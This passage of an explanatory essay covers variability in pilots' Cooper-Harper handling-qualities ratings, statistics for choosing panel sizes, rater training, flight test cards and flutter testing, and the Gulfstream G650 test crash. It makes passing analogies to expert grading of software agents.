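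The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.0 at the good end of the scale and 2.0 in the middle. Individual pilots also differed in how far they strayed from the group's average. The median was about 1.3, so roughly half of a typical pilot's ratings were within a point of the average, but the figure was 0.78 for the two closest pilots and 2.69 for the furthest. Six engineers, some with piloting experience, did the same task and agreed with the average about as well as the pilots did. Because the engineers flew the simulator themselves, their results don't show that people who only watch would agree equally well.

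Part of the spread may come from the rating scale. Taylor and Iliff (1966), in *Recent Research Directed Toward the Prediction of Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities*, called it a modified Cooper scale, but the scale repeated adjectives across the same two boundaries as Cornell's and had no decision tree. Pilots might have agreed more closely if they had used the 1969 scale.

Taylor and Iliff also tested whether pilots agree better when they know what the aircraft is for. Some of the pilots rated the same characteristics again for five missions, including a bomber, a supersonic airliner and a light aircraft for inexperienced civilians. Their average ratings got worse, usually by about a point, because the aircraft didn't meet some of the missions' requirements, and the spread of ratings did not shrink. This seems to be only weak evidence against Cooper and Harper's advice to define the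 mission, because each definition was just a sentence or two. The airliner definition, for example, required "smooth and sure" control but gave no numerical standard for it.

Pilots' ratings agree more at the good end of the scale partly because the scale stops at 1. Taylor and Iliff could reproduce most of their results by assuming that pilots' judgements always have a standard deviation of 2.0 and that any judgement beyond the end of the scale is recorded as a 1 or a 10. If an aircraft's true average is 1, half the judgements would be better than 1, but pilots can only record them as 1. The recorded average then rises to about 1.8 and the standard deviation falls to about 1.2. In this model, pilots disagree as much about an excellent aircraft as about a mediocre one, but the scale can't record all of their disagreement about the excellent one.

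### Repeated ratings, ship landings and emergencies

Pilots also sometimes give the same aircraft different ratings on different occasions. Gedeon found some evidence of this by accident when four pilots in his sailplane survey filled in questionnaires for the same aircraft twice. More than 93% of their 348 pairs of ratings differed by no more than one point. That is encouraging, but the pilots were rating familiar types from memory, and some may have remembered their earlier answers. A pilot who flies an unfamiliar aircraft on two different days has more reason to change his rating.

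Scroggs, Dronfield and Smith (2023), in *Inter- and Intra- Pilot Rating Variability during Dynamic Interface Simulations*, examined how ratings varied between pilots and how much each pilot's own ratings varied. Pilots made a large number of simulated helicopter landings on ships, some in repeated wind conditions and many in winds that differed only slightly. They rated each landing on the Cooper-Harper scale and on the 1-to-5 Deck Interface Pilot Effort Scale. Most standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.8.

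These figures are much smaller than NASA's, but Scroggs and colleagues still considered them fairly high. The pilots very rarely gave a Cooper-Harper rating of 1 or of 7 and above, so they effectively used a five-point scale, from 2 to 6. A standard deviation of 0.8 is large on a scale that short. It is also nearly the difference between a 3, which means the aircraft needs no improvement, and a 4, which means it does. Scroggs and colleagues advise repeating test points often enough to give confidence in the results.

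The widest disagreement comes from a 2024 University of São Paulo study, *Handling Qualities Rating Scale*, by Turazza, Macedo and Bidinotto. Test pilots flew a moving simulator programmed to behave like a Boeing 777 and dealt with emergencies such as a dead engine, a weakened elevator and ice on the wings. Every pilot had the same briefing and starting conditions, but ratings of the same task ranged from 2 to 9. For one task with the weakened elevator, they ranged from 2 to 7, although no pilot's flight crossed any limit in a separate set of numerical criteria for loss of control.

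These pilots may have disagreed so much more than the ones landing on ships for several reasons. An emergency forces a pilot to improvise, and two pilots may improvise very differently. The researchers also made the simulator read the stick less often, to imitate exaggerated or delayed crew inputs. In the icing scenario, it read the stick once a second instead of 60 times. A pilot who makes small, patient inputs would notice that delay much less than one who makes quick corrections. With only a handful of pilots, one unusual rating can also widen the range a lot, so a range of 2 to 9 can't be compared directly with a standard deviation.

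### What shifts a pilot's rating

Rotor & Wing describes pilots' comparison with aircraft they have flown before as an unconscious bias. A pilot used to a heavy, slow-rolling transport may like an ordinary roll response that a fighter pilot finds dull. The size of this effect is unclear. Taylor and Iliff recorded each pilot's hours in each class of aircraft but didn't analyse whether those hours explained his ratings, and 18 pilots with such mixed careers would have been too few to settle the question.

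Pilots also compare an aircraft with the others in the same test, so a mediocre one may seem good straight after a terrible one. Bailey and colleagues therefore want the running order to include clearly good and clearly bad aircraft from time to time, so that pilots keep a sense of the whole scale. They repeat Cooper and Harper's observation that pilots are reluctant to give a 1 in case something better comes along later. The NASA survey gives this some support, because the statistical model predicted more ratings at the good end than the pilots gave, though the model is too crude to show why.

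A pilot adapts to an aircraft while testing it. By the fourth landing he may be correcting for a slow roll response without noticing, and he rates the aircraft better although it hasn't changed. If every pilot flies aircraft A first and B second, B benefits from the practice they had in A. A team can have half the pilots fly B first to spread this benefit evenly, though the pilots will still adapt. It can also repeat an early evaluation near the end to see whether the rating has improved.

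A pilot's technique can hide a fault altogether, as a gentle sidestep can in the offset landing. The São Paulo study may contain another example. On one task with the weakened elevator, the two pilots who gave the best ratings controlled pitch differently from the others, and only they stayed inside all the loss-of-control limits. Their technique may well have made the flight easier.

Knowing what the engineers changed may also bias a pilot. A pilot who is told about a new roll damper, for example, may look for an improvement in roll and find one. Bailey and colleagues recommend hiding such details, though they note that the practice has critics, and the support for it comes mainly from experience. The NASA survey can't show how much difference hiding the details makes, because every pilot in it was blind to the design. To find out, experimenters would have to tell half the pilots about a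 change, mislead some of them about it, and compare their ratings of the same aircraft.

The evidence that pilots avoid bad ratings is mixed. The ship-landing pilots hardly ever gave a rating worse than 6, but perhaps few of the landings deserved one. The São Paulo pilots were willing to give a 9. New evaluators who still blame themselves for a poor landing could rate an aircraft too kindly, but nobody in these studies measured the size of this effect.

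Loyalty to an employer or a program is the least studied of these biases. A company's test pilot knows that a rating of 7 could delay an aircraft his colleagues have worked on for years, and a military pilot may want a program to survive. These are good reasons to suspect bias, but none of these experiments compared the ratings of loyal and independent pilots. Even the São Paulo study could not detect loyalty, because the pilots Embraer helped to recruit rated a simulated Boeing. A direct test would have pilots from two manufacturers rate both companies' aircraft, ideally in a simulator that hid which was which.

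Senior pilots can also bias ratings. Gedeon complained of some, "not without local authority", who treated their own opinion as the only correct one and insisted that everyone agree. If a group discusses an aircraft before rating it, this pressure can produce excellent agreement that reflects only one pilot's judgement. Collecting each rating before any discussion is a simple precaution, and it would be just as useful with a panel of experts who grade AI agents.

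### How many pilots a test needs

Random disagreement affects the average rating less as the number of pilots rises. The usual measure of uncertainty in an average is its standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. With five pilots and a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.9 either way. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the margin is about 1.8, so the 95% interval around an average rating of 4 runs from about 2.2 to 5.8.

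Those margins apply only if the team already knows the standard deviation from earlier work. If the team has to estimate it from the same five ratings, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the margins grow to about 1.2 and 2.5.

To tell an aircraft that averages 3 from one that averages 4, the team has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of one point. If different pilots rate each aircraft, the number needed for each is about

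2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)².

For a one-point difference, this comes to 16 pilots per aircraft when the standard deviation is 1.0, and 63 when it is 2.0. The team needs fewer pilots if each one flies both aircraft, because a harsh pilot rates both harshly and the effect cancels out in the comparison. If half the variance comes from such steady differences between pilots, the team needs only 8 or 32 pilots in total.

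| | Standard deviation 1.0 | Standard deviation 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average from five pilots | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 95% margin around that average | ±0.9 | ±1.8 |
| Pilots per aircraft to tell a 3 from a 4, with different pilots for each | 16 | 63 |
| Total pilots to tell a 3 from a 4, if all fly both and half the variance is steady | 8 | 32 |

The NASA survey provides a little support for the assumption that half the variance is steady. One engineer's raw ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 from the pilots' average. When Taylor and Iliff smoothed his ratings across many similar aircraft, which removes much of the random variation, the standard deviation fell to 1.00, cutting the variance by nearly half. The remaining variance presumably came from lasting differences between his judgement and the pilots'. This is only one engineer, so a team should estimate the split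 from its own repeated flights.

Gedeon reached similar margins by another route. He found that sailplane pilots' ratings spread out roughly like the number of heads in nine tosses of a biased coin, plus one. From this he derived a 90% margin for an average rating x from n pilots:

0.5 × √((x − 1)(10 − x) ÷ n).

For an average rating of 4 from five pilots, the formula gives a margin of 0.95. This falls between the 90% margins of 0.7 and 1.5 that the NASA standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.0 would give. His scale ran the other way, with 10 as the best rating, but the formula gives the same margin whichever end of the scale is best.

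All these calculations assume that the steps between ratings are equal. An ordinal alternative is to count how many pilots call the aircraft satisfactory without improvement, since that decision separates a 3 from a 4. If all five pilots say yes, the team can say with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of similar pilots would agree, because five pilots drawn from a group in which 55% would say yes will all say yes about one time in twenty. To claim at least 90% with the same confidence, the team would need 29 pilots, all saying yes. This method requires no assumption about spacing, but it discards the difference between a 4 and a 9.

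Few programs can afford 29 test pilots, let alone 63. To get statistically significant results, Bailey and colleagues advise programs to "measure big differences". If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.0, detecting a three-point difference takes only about seven pilots per aircraft. A few pilots may therefore be enough to find a serious fault, even if they cannot show that one refinement is slightly better than another.

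### More flights or more pilots

A team with a fixed number of flights can use many pilots briefly or a few for longer. Bailey and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Kidd and Bull in which the ratings of a few pilots given longer evaluations had the same central tendency as those of a larger group given shorter ones. The larger group's comments were worse.

However, repeat flights by the same pilots reduce only part of the uncertainty about how pilots in general would rate an aircraft. Suppose the steady differences between pilots and the random variation in each pilot's ratings both have a standard deviation of 0.9. Together they give about the 1.3 found in the NASA survey. One rating from each of five pilots then gives an average with a standard error of 0.57, and four ratings from each reduce it to 0.45. Using 20 pilots for those 20 flights instead reduces it to 0.28.

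Blind repeat evaluations mainly show whether a pilot agrees with himself. Bailey and colleagues report that teams typically repeat 10 to 20% of the evaluations, often the most interesting ones, without telling the pilot which ones are repeats. If the pilot gives a 4 the first time and a 7 the second, the engineers shouldn't make much of a three-point difference between him and a colleague. Constant blind testing can unsettle pilots, so engineers should reassure them that their ratings aren't far from everyone else's. After the formal ratings, the team can reveal the designs and let the pilots look for the effect of each change.

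### Whether a better scale would help

Some engineers blame the scale for the disagreement between pilots. In *Cooper-Harper Rating Variability* (1989), Wilson and Riley tried to reduce it with the computer display that showed pilots only one branch of the decision tree. Bailey and colleagues consider the scale's alleged faults minor compared with a badly defined task.

Harris, Gautrey and colleagues (2000), in *The Cranfield aircraft handling qualities rating scale*, argued that a single number can't show what is wrong with an aircraft, and noted that critics had found the Cooper-Harper scale unreliable. Their own scale draws on the Cooper-Harper scale and NASA's Task Load Index, and has pilots rate several dimensions separately. They tried it in a simulator with two tasks, in-flight refuelling and an approach and landing, and varied how the aircraft's control system responded to the pilot.

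The new ratings correlated strongly with Cooper-Harper ratings, and Harris and colleagues report that the new ones had higher test/re-test reliability, meaning that a pilot's ratings changed less when he repeated the evaluation. Different pilots might not agree any better, though, because each could be consistently harsh or lenient. Combining several answers also tends to cancel random errors, so some of the improvement might have come from asking more questions. A separate score for each dimension still helps an engineer see what to fix, although a good comment card provides much of the same information.

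### Training raters

Airlines and flying schools have the same problem when instructors grade pilots. These instructors resemble evaluators of AI agents more than test pilots do, because they can all watch the same recording. However, they grade the pilot's performance and don't need to judge how an aircraft feels.

Pilots also grade the same flying differently. *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings* reports a study in which 92 airline pilots watched videos of poor, average and good flying in a simulator and graded them on six criteria. The grades varied considerably between examiners, captains and first officers.

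Xie's *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation* tested whether training improves agreement. At Purdue University, 29 flight instructors graded scripted videos of student pilots twice. In between, some of them attended a workshop on how to observe behaviour, what each grading category covers and what each level of performance looks like, while the rest served as a control group. Afterwards the trained instructors agreed significantly better with each other and with a reference grade. The control group makes this fairly strong evidence, because without it the improvement might have come from practice alone.

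A smaller experiment, *Gold Standards Training and Evaluator Calibration of Pilot School Check Instructors* (Cairns, 2021), was less conclusive. Ten instructors who conduct flight tests at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University graded videos of instrument flying from 1 to 5. Three expert evaluators had already agreed on a "gold standard" grade for each task. A facilitator showed the instructors where their grades differed from this standard, led a discussion of the reasons, and then had them grade new videos of the same manoeuvres flown by different pilots.

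Cairns compared 33 graded tasks from before and after the training, using raw agreement, kappa and measures of each instructor's accuracy. He expected all of these measures to improve, but the results were mixed. He considered the training promising, partly because of the instructors' comments. The instructors' earlier training was already highly standardised, so they may have had less room to improve than Xie's group. The study also had no control group, so it's hard to separate the effect of the discussion from that of practice.

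Training raters to agree can also make them agree on the wrong thing. Halldale's *EATS Data*, an article on airline instructors' grading, distinguishes agreement among instructors from agreement with the airline's standard. *A Gold Standards Approach to Training Instructors to Evaluate Crew Performance* warns that one class of instructors may agree among themselves but differ from the next class. It recommends training everyone against grades from the company's most experienced instructors. This makes the classes comparable, but the standard is still expert opinion. If the senior instructors all overlook the same mistake, the training will teach everyone else to overlook it.

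Another remedy is to correct the raters' scores instead of changing how they rate. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* describes a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity, so that a crew's scores can be adjusted for a harsh examiner. The raters have to grade enough of the same performances for the model to distinguish a harsh examiner from a weak crew. The model also does little to resolve a disagreement between two pilots about one particular fault if their ratings are otherwise similar.

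### Weighting experts by known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. He first asks them questions whose answers he knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above.

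Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. A well-calibrated expert should have about one true value fall below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Expert A's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, while expert B's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. B's ranges missed 10 true values, when they should have missed about two. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. It is about 0.97 for A and 0.0001 for B.

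The method multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, because an expert can capture the truth just by giving very wide ranges. The product is the expert's weight, but experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold get zero weight. The final forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Cooper-Harper ratings don't fit this method directly, because nobody can look up an aircraft's correct rating. A team could instead ask pilots to predict something measurable, such as how many of the next 20 landings by other pilots will fall outside the limits for adequate performance. For a software agent, experts might predict how many of the next 50 invoices it will reconcile correctly. The scores would show whose forecasts to trust, but a good forecaster may not be good at judging their own workload. Giving any pilot a weight of zero is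 also risky, because that pilot may be the only one who found the fault.

### Disagreement that reveals a real difference

Engineers would lose information if they treated every difference between ratings as an error. Bailey and colleagues, citing Wilson and Riley, point out that pilots with different experience, training and tastes perform best with somewhat different aircraft. Most pilots still agree on what is clearly good. Disagreements tend to occur at the boundary between good and bad handling, and with aircraft that behave well up to a point and then suddenly don't.

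Gedeon found a similar pattern in his sailplane ratings. In 8% of the 175 distributions, always for bad characteristics, the ratings looked like a mixture of two groups. He suggested that some pilots considered the characteristic essential while others thought it mattered little. Adding more pilots in such a case would make the average more precise but would not reduce the disagreement between the groups.

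Debriefings by Turazza and colleagues suggest that pilots' ratings differed for several reasons, which complicates their conclusion that testers need a tool free of pilots' subjectivity. The pilots who controlled pitch differently may have been rating different flights. On an instrument approach with the weakened elevator, only one pilot reported a high workload, saying that the aircraft didn't follow his inputs and that he constantly had to think about its response. He hadn't used an unusual technique, so the researchers attributed his rating to how he perceived the workload. In another task, one pilot gave a much worse rating than the rest, and his comments didn't explain it. Only this last rating looks as if it could be plain error, but nobody asked him to fly the task again to check.

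An engineer can often separate these cases by repeating the flight and comparing the pilots' control recordings and comments. If a pilot's second rating differs greatly from his first, much of the disagreement may be due to chance. If he is consistent but his recordings show larger or quicker inputs than his colleagues', the aircraft probably behaves differently for people who fly as he does. Similar recordings and comments but different ratings suggest that the pilots disagree about how serious a fault is, as they did about the abrupt roll response that some rated 4 and others 7. The team then has to decide whose standard to apply.

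The right response also depends on the purpose of the test. When a team is verifying a finished design rather than searching for faults, Bailey and colleagues want every pilot to fly in a prescribed way, which makes the ratings vary less. But if future pilots will fly the aircraft both gently and aggressively, a test that permits only gentle flying will produce good agreement and miss any fault that appears only in aggressive flying.

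The raters in *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings* only observed, so differences in their own flying can't explain why their ratings differed. In the second study, 18 pilots worked in pairs and explained their reasoning to each other as they graded videos, and there were good reasons for much of the variation. A rater who disagrees with the majority therefore isn't necessarily careless, even when everyone has seen the same thing.

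Evaluators of software agents have to allow for variation in the agent as well as in the experts. An agent may reconcile an account carefully in one run and skip half the invoices in the next. If a different expert grades each run, their marks could differ and both be correct. Having several experts grade the log of one run shows how much the experts disagree, and having each of them grade several runs shows how much the agent varies.

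## Test cards and envelope expansion in practice

Before anyone writes a test card, the team has to decide what the flight is meant to find out.

### From a requirement to a card

*Test Plan Author's Guide* (Van Peteghem, Liebmann and colleagues, 2021), a handbook for the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, starts test planning with what the customer needs. Engineers derive a test objective from each requirement, then work out the measures that address it, then the data they have to collect. The plan should be detailed enough for another experienced team to run the test from it. The guide also warns against pasting in text from an older plan, because even a small difference between two aircraft can make the old method wrong.

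Suppose a customer wants a training aircraft that students can hold in a steep, level turn without straining. Nobody can measure "without straining" directly, so the test objective is to find out how hard the pilot has to pull on the stick. The team plans to measure the average pull over 20 seconds of steady turning at 30 and 45 degrees of bank, to the left and right, at two speeds, which makes eight test points.

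A plan should also keep safety requirements separate from data requirements, so that the crew knows what to do when something breaks. If the airspeed reading fails during the turns, the crew flies home. If the stick-force sensor fails, the crew can't get useful data from these eight points but can still do other tests on the same flight.

*Test Plan/Card Creation and Approval*, from the Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP), describes a European manufacturer where the design department writes a test specification and a test leader turns it into a plan. At a Californian manufacturer in SETP's *Card Creation and Approval*, drafting each card includes discussions with an engineer and the pilot. A test conductor then finishes the cards, assembles them into a deck for the flight, and checks the aircraft's records for changes that might affect the tests. The team can still amend a card at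 the preflight meeting. Afterwards, the test conductor, the test coordinator, the pilot in command and the chief experimental test pilot sign it.

### Inside a test card

The Californian company's sample card is for measuring landing distance when part of one wheel's braking system has failed. It lists the test's purpose, the aircraft's weight and the switch positions that differ from a normal landing. The pilot must hold the approach speed within 2 knots from 500 feet down to 50 feet, brake fully about a second after the main wheels touch, and not use reverse thrust. The card requires three good runs at each flap setting.

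A simpler, invented card for one of the turns might look like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure the pull needed to hold a level left turn at 45 degrees of bank |
| Needed first | 30-degree turn flown, with stick force close to prediction |
| Entry conditions | 10,000 ft, 200 knots, wings level, landing gear and flaps up, smooth air |
| Steps | Trim for level flight and start recording. Report "on conditions". When cleared, roll left to 45 degrees, hold for 30 seconds, then roll level |
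| Tolerances | Height within 100 ft, speed within 5 knots, bank within 3 degrees |
| Limits | No lower than 8,000 ft, no slower than 160 knots, no more than 50 degrees of bank or 1.6 g |
| Data | Stick force, bank, height, airspeed and g, plus the pilot's comments |
| Call to stop | Anyone calls "terminate" at a limit or after an unexpected roll. The pilot eases the pull, rolls level and adds power |

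A test card sets tolerances to protect the data and limits to protect the aircraft. If the pilot drifts 150 feet off height, the data is out of tolerance and the crew flies the turn again. A minimum speed limit guards against a stall. Suppose the aircraft stalls at 120 knots in straight flight. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load on the wings, so at 1.6 g it stalls at about 152 knots, and a crew that stops the test at 160 knots has a margin of about 8 knots. A software agent's card could likewise distinguish runs to repeat from runs to stop.

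The control room helps the crew stay inside both. *Flight Test Brevity Codes*, a guide from the US Air Force Test Pilot School, recommends calling "increase" or "decrease" followed by the name of the parameter. "Check airspeed" is a worse call, because a pilot who has let the speed drift has probably stopped looking at it and won't know which way to correct. Automatic limits do part of this work on VISTA, since renamed the X-62A.

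Crews can also get into trouble between manoeuvres. The cards in *Test Run Flow* therefore include the recovery from each run and the set-up for the next. The control room clears the crew twice, first to set up the test condition and then, once they report reaching it, to begin the manoeuvre.

### Hazard analysis and the safety review board

For a risky test, the team also writes a hazard analysis. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the business-jet maker Gulfstream did this. For each test of medium or high risk, the company listed what could go wrong, how likely and severe it was, how to prevent it, and what the crew should do if it happened anyway. For the 45-degree turn, one hazard is a stall. The minimum speed makes a stall less likely, the minimum height gives the pilot room to recover,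 and the last line of the card gives the recovery steps.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, used the term "high-risk" for tests that still present a significant risk after every precaution, so even a well-prepared test can be high-risk. Someone then has to decide whether the result is worth that risk. The engineers who need the data are poorly placed to decide, because they may have a deadline and have already convinced themselves that the test is sound. A safety review board brings in managers, pilots and engineers from other departments to question the plan before anyone flies it.

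In practice this separation is often incomplete. About 30 people attended the Gulfstream board that reviewed the G650 jet's take-off and landing tests in October 2010. The director of flight test co-chaired the board, and the engineer who presented the hazards also led the tests. The FAA had no stake in Gulfstream's schedule, but Gulfstream needed its agreement to the risk assessments only for certification flights, which FAA staff supervised. The FAA had no formal authority over the earlier development flights.

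### Flutter testing, one speed at a time

Flutter is an oscillation, caused by the interaction of airflow with a structure's stiffness and inertia, that can tear off a wing or tail. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, traces the first formal test to 1935, when von Schlippe in Germany vibrated an aircraft at increasing airspeeds and plotted the size of its response. A rapid increase would be a sign that flutter was near. The method worked on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed, probably because the equipment for shaking it and recording the response was inadequate.

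Modern teams begin with calculations and wind-tunnel tests to predict where flutter will occur. *Introduction to Flight Test Engineering* (Stoliker, 1995) has a chapter on the flight tests that follow. Teams usually start at high altitude, where the thin air exerts less force at a given speed. At each test point, the crew holds speed and altitude while a device shakes the structure or the pilot jerks the controls. Engineers measure how quickly the oscillation dies away.

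They express this as a damping coefficient. At 0.10 each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before, and at 0.03 it is about 9% smaller. At zero the oscillation never dies away, and below zero it grows.

The engineers then compare the measured damping with the prediction. If either the flutter engineer or the flight test engineer thinks the two values differ significantly, the team stops until someone has explained the difference. Otherwise, the team extends the damping trend to the next speed and decides whether to fly at it. The speed steps get smaller near the predicted flutter speed or when damping falls rapidly. The test pilot can stop the series at any time.

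Suppose engineers predict damping of 0.10 at 300 knots, 0.08 at 320 and 0.06 at 340. If the measurements match, a straight line through them reaches zero at 400 knots, and 360 is a reasonable next step. If the crew instead measures 0.045 at 340 knots, the wing is still stable, but a line through the last two measurements reaches zero at about 366 knots. The planned step to 360 would then take the aircraft within about 6 knots of flutter.

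Under the military requirements in Stoliker's book, flutter must begin at least 15% above the aircraft's maximum design speed, and the damping of any critical oscillation must be at least 0.03 up to that maximum. If flutter begins at 400 knots, the maximum design speed can be no more than about 348 knots.

Kehoe gives two cases in which a team got good warning. On a KC-135 tanker with modified wingtips, two oscillations began to reinforce each other as speed increased. Damping fell gradually, and the team stopped when it was no longer safe to continue. On an F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line through the earlier damping measurements closely predicted the speed at which damping would reach zero. Engineers could check this prediction because the oscillation in that configuration stays limited in size, so the pilot could safely fly to that speed.

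This care takes a lot of flying. The F-14 fighter needed 489 shaking runs to clear its basic envelope.

### When small steps give no warning

Small steps are safer only if behaviour changes smoothly from one to the next. Kehoe notes that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and he doubts that the methods of the time could predict such sudden changes. He considers the acceleration between test points the most critical part of the test, because engineers watched raw traces during it without calculating damping. NASA Tech Briefs' *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (2003) recommends relying heavily on methods based on flight data at the final, high-speed points. A model's errors matter most there, but the team still needs data from a point close to flutter.

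Warning signs also have to appear before the failure, and the test has to bring them out. In one test in the 1950s, small rockets attached to the aircraft set off flutter 5 knots below a speed at which kicking the rudder had produced no sign of it. The Transavia PL12, a light aircraft tested in 1986, passed its flutter test, but its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently on a later flight because rough air shook it harder than the testers had. An uneventful test point is therefore weak evidence of safety if the test didn't disturb the aircraft enough.

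Finally, the aircraft has to stay the same, or results from last week's flight may not apply to today's. Stoliker's book warns that even a minor structural change, different bombs or a partly empty fuel tank can have major effects on flutter. At the company described in SETP's *Flight Briefings*, the test conductor keeps the current list of operating limits and has to understand the reason for each one, while an aircraft coordinator tracks every engineering order that changes the aircraft. The warning devices have to stay the same too, and Gulfstream had changed one shortly before its accident.

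### The Gulfstream G650

On April 2, 2011, a Gulfstream G650 crashed during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, killing both pilots and both flight test engineers on board. The crew were simulating an engine failure. At 105 knots the co-pilot pulled the right engine back to idle, and the captain then had to raise the nose and pass a height of 35 feet at a target speed of 135 knots. A lower speed at that height shortens the take-off, and Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could use 6,000-foot runways.

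The right wing stalled as the aircraft left the ground. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and this happens at a smaller angle close to the ground. Gulfstream expected a stall at 13.1 degrees and had set the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls as a warning, to go off at 12.3. The NTSB found that the wing stalled at about 11.2 degrees, so the pilots had no warning. The aircraft rolled right, dragged its wingtip along the runway, hit a concrete structure and burned.

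The same wing had stalled in two earlier tests. On flight 88, in November 2010, the pilot raised the nose 3 degrees too far and the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lift-off. The team blamed his technique and repeated the test immediately. Later that month he showed colleagues that the angle of attack had reached only 11.5 degrees, while they expected a stall at 12.2. Nobody at the briefing considered whether the wing had stalled early.

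On flight 132, in March 2011, another G650 take-off ended in an 8-degree roll to the right. The pilots and the engineer who led the tests suspected a stall. But the recorded angle of attack had again been 11.5 degrees, and the engineer expected no stall below 13. He and a senior test pilot decided that the aircraft had been disturbed sideways, and that the roll was worse because a device that steadies the nose was switched off. They suspended engine-failure take-offs until it was working again. After the accident, Gulfstream and the NTSB analysed the data and found that the wing had stalled at 11.6 degrees on flight 88 and 11.0 on flight 132.

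In envelope expansion, the measurement is supposed to test the prediction. Here the team used the prediction to explain away the measurement.

A week before flight 132, engineers had also raised the stick shaker's setting from 85% to 90% because it kept going off and spoiling tests. On this scale, 0% is the angle of attack at which the wing produces no lift, and 100% is the angle at which it stalls well above the ground. The angle of attack peaked at about 86% on flight 132, so the old setting would probably have triggered the shaker. For the accident take-off, the change cut the assumed safety margin from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. The vice president who co-chaired the safety review board said he didn't hear of the change until after the accident.

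Meanwhile, in all 11 take-offs that the crew completed on the day of the accident, the aircraft was 4 to 12 knots above its target speed at 35 feet. The crew responded by pausing for less and less time at the planned nose-up angle of 9 degrees before pulling up further. But the targets were wrong. Gulfstream had set them at the lowest speeds the regulations allowed, using a method from an earlier aircraft, and had not checked that the G650 could achieve them. The company later raised the 135-knot target to 150 knots.

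With a better card, the crew might have stopped testing before the crash. The day before, the lead engineer had told the team to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees during the initial part. The card listed the 9-degree pitch target but not the 11-degree limit or how long either applied. Two Gulfstream test pilots thought they could exceed the target whenever they needed to control speed, while two performance engineers thought it applied until the wheels left the ground. On the tenth take-off, the nose reached 11 degrees half a second after lift-off. An engineer in the ground trailer radioed that the pitch was "a little high", the captain explained why, and they carried on until the aircraft crashed two take-offs later. Nobody in the trailer was assigned to compare pitch with the limit.

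The hazard analysis had rated these take-offs high risk, but it listed only two hazards, leaving the runway and touching the ground, and gave both a low probability. It omitted a stall at low altitude and an unexpected roll, although two earlier Gulfstream models had rolled in similar tests. The safety review board did not meet again after either G650 roll. Gulfstream was also under pressure to finish, and two days before the accident the FAA had written to the company about its "overly aggressive schedule".

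### The investigators' recommendations

The NTSB blamed the unvalidated speeds, the team's increasingly aggressive attempts to reach them and the poor investigation of the two rolls. It listed Gulfstream's management of the test program as a contributing factor. It also cited guidance in a US Naval Test Pilot School manual that testers should stop after an unexpected result until someone has analysed and explained it. Gulfstream had no adequate process to ensure that senior engineers did this.

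The board made ten recommendations. It asked the FAA to warn manufacturers that a wing may produce less maximum lift near the ground than in free air. It also asked the FAA and the Flight Test Safety Committee, an industry body, to write guidance on running test programs and managing their safety. It asked Gulfstream to have outside experts audit its safety management before its next major program, and to share what it had learned. The remaining recommendations were about giving airports and their fire crews advance notice of high-risk tests.

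Gulfstream had already changed much of its procedure. It added a low-altitude stall to the hazard analysis and classed it as catastrophic. It also appointed a safety officer who reports directly to the company's president, so the officer can question a test with some independence from the people who need its results.

This kind of evidence is good for showing how an accident happened. The flight data establish that the wing stalled below the predicted angle three times, and recordings show what the crew said about the limit. The evidence is less useful for showing how much a procedure reduces risk, because investigators study the program that crashed and nobody counts the programs that skipped a review without crashing. A team that ignores an odd result usually survives, so we can't tell from the accident alone how often stopping would have mattered.

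Gulfstream's earlier jets offer a rough comparison. When the GIV and GV rolled unexpectedly in similar tests, the company analysed both events thoroughly, which the NTSB credits with controlling the risk in those programs. However, those rolls were harder to ignore because the GIV had struck its wingtip on the runway and the GV had landed hard, and both aircraft were different from the G650. Gulfstream also repeated the G650 tests successfully after the accident, but by then it had new speeds, a new take-off technique and a recalculated stall warning as well as stricter reviews. These comparisons aren't controlled, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the reviews.

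## Rating scales adapted to automated and AI-flown aircraft

A Cooper-Harper rating is partly a report of the pilot's own compensation. If software flies the approach, the pilot has none to report because he corrected nothing, even if he sat tensely with his hands near the controls. The software may have made hundreds of small corrections that nobody felt.

The same good touchdown can get very different ratings depending on the pilot's effort. An observer who gives it a 2 by guesswork is rating only the touchdown, which instruments measure better.

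Even when a pilot is flying, the standard scales evaluate human and machine as a team, as Defense Acquisition Magazine points out, so a skilful, alert pilot can improve the rating of a poor aircraft. An authority deciding whether the aircraft may fly without a pilot needs to know how it performs without that help.

### NASA's proposal for rating automation

Bailey and colleagues faced this problem because they expected future spacecraft to fly themselves most of the time. In their view, automation changes only who or what works the controls. They propose three evaluations for any task that automation will fly.

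In the first, pilots fly the task by hand and rate it. They learn what the automation must do to succeed, which prepares them to step in, and the engineers learn which displays and outside views a human needs to follow what is happening. Bailey and colleagues don't mean that crews should, or even could, fly the task by hand in service.

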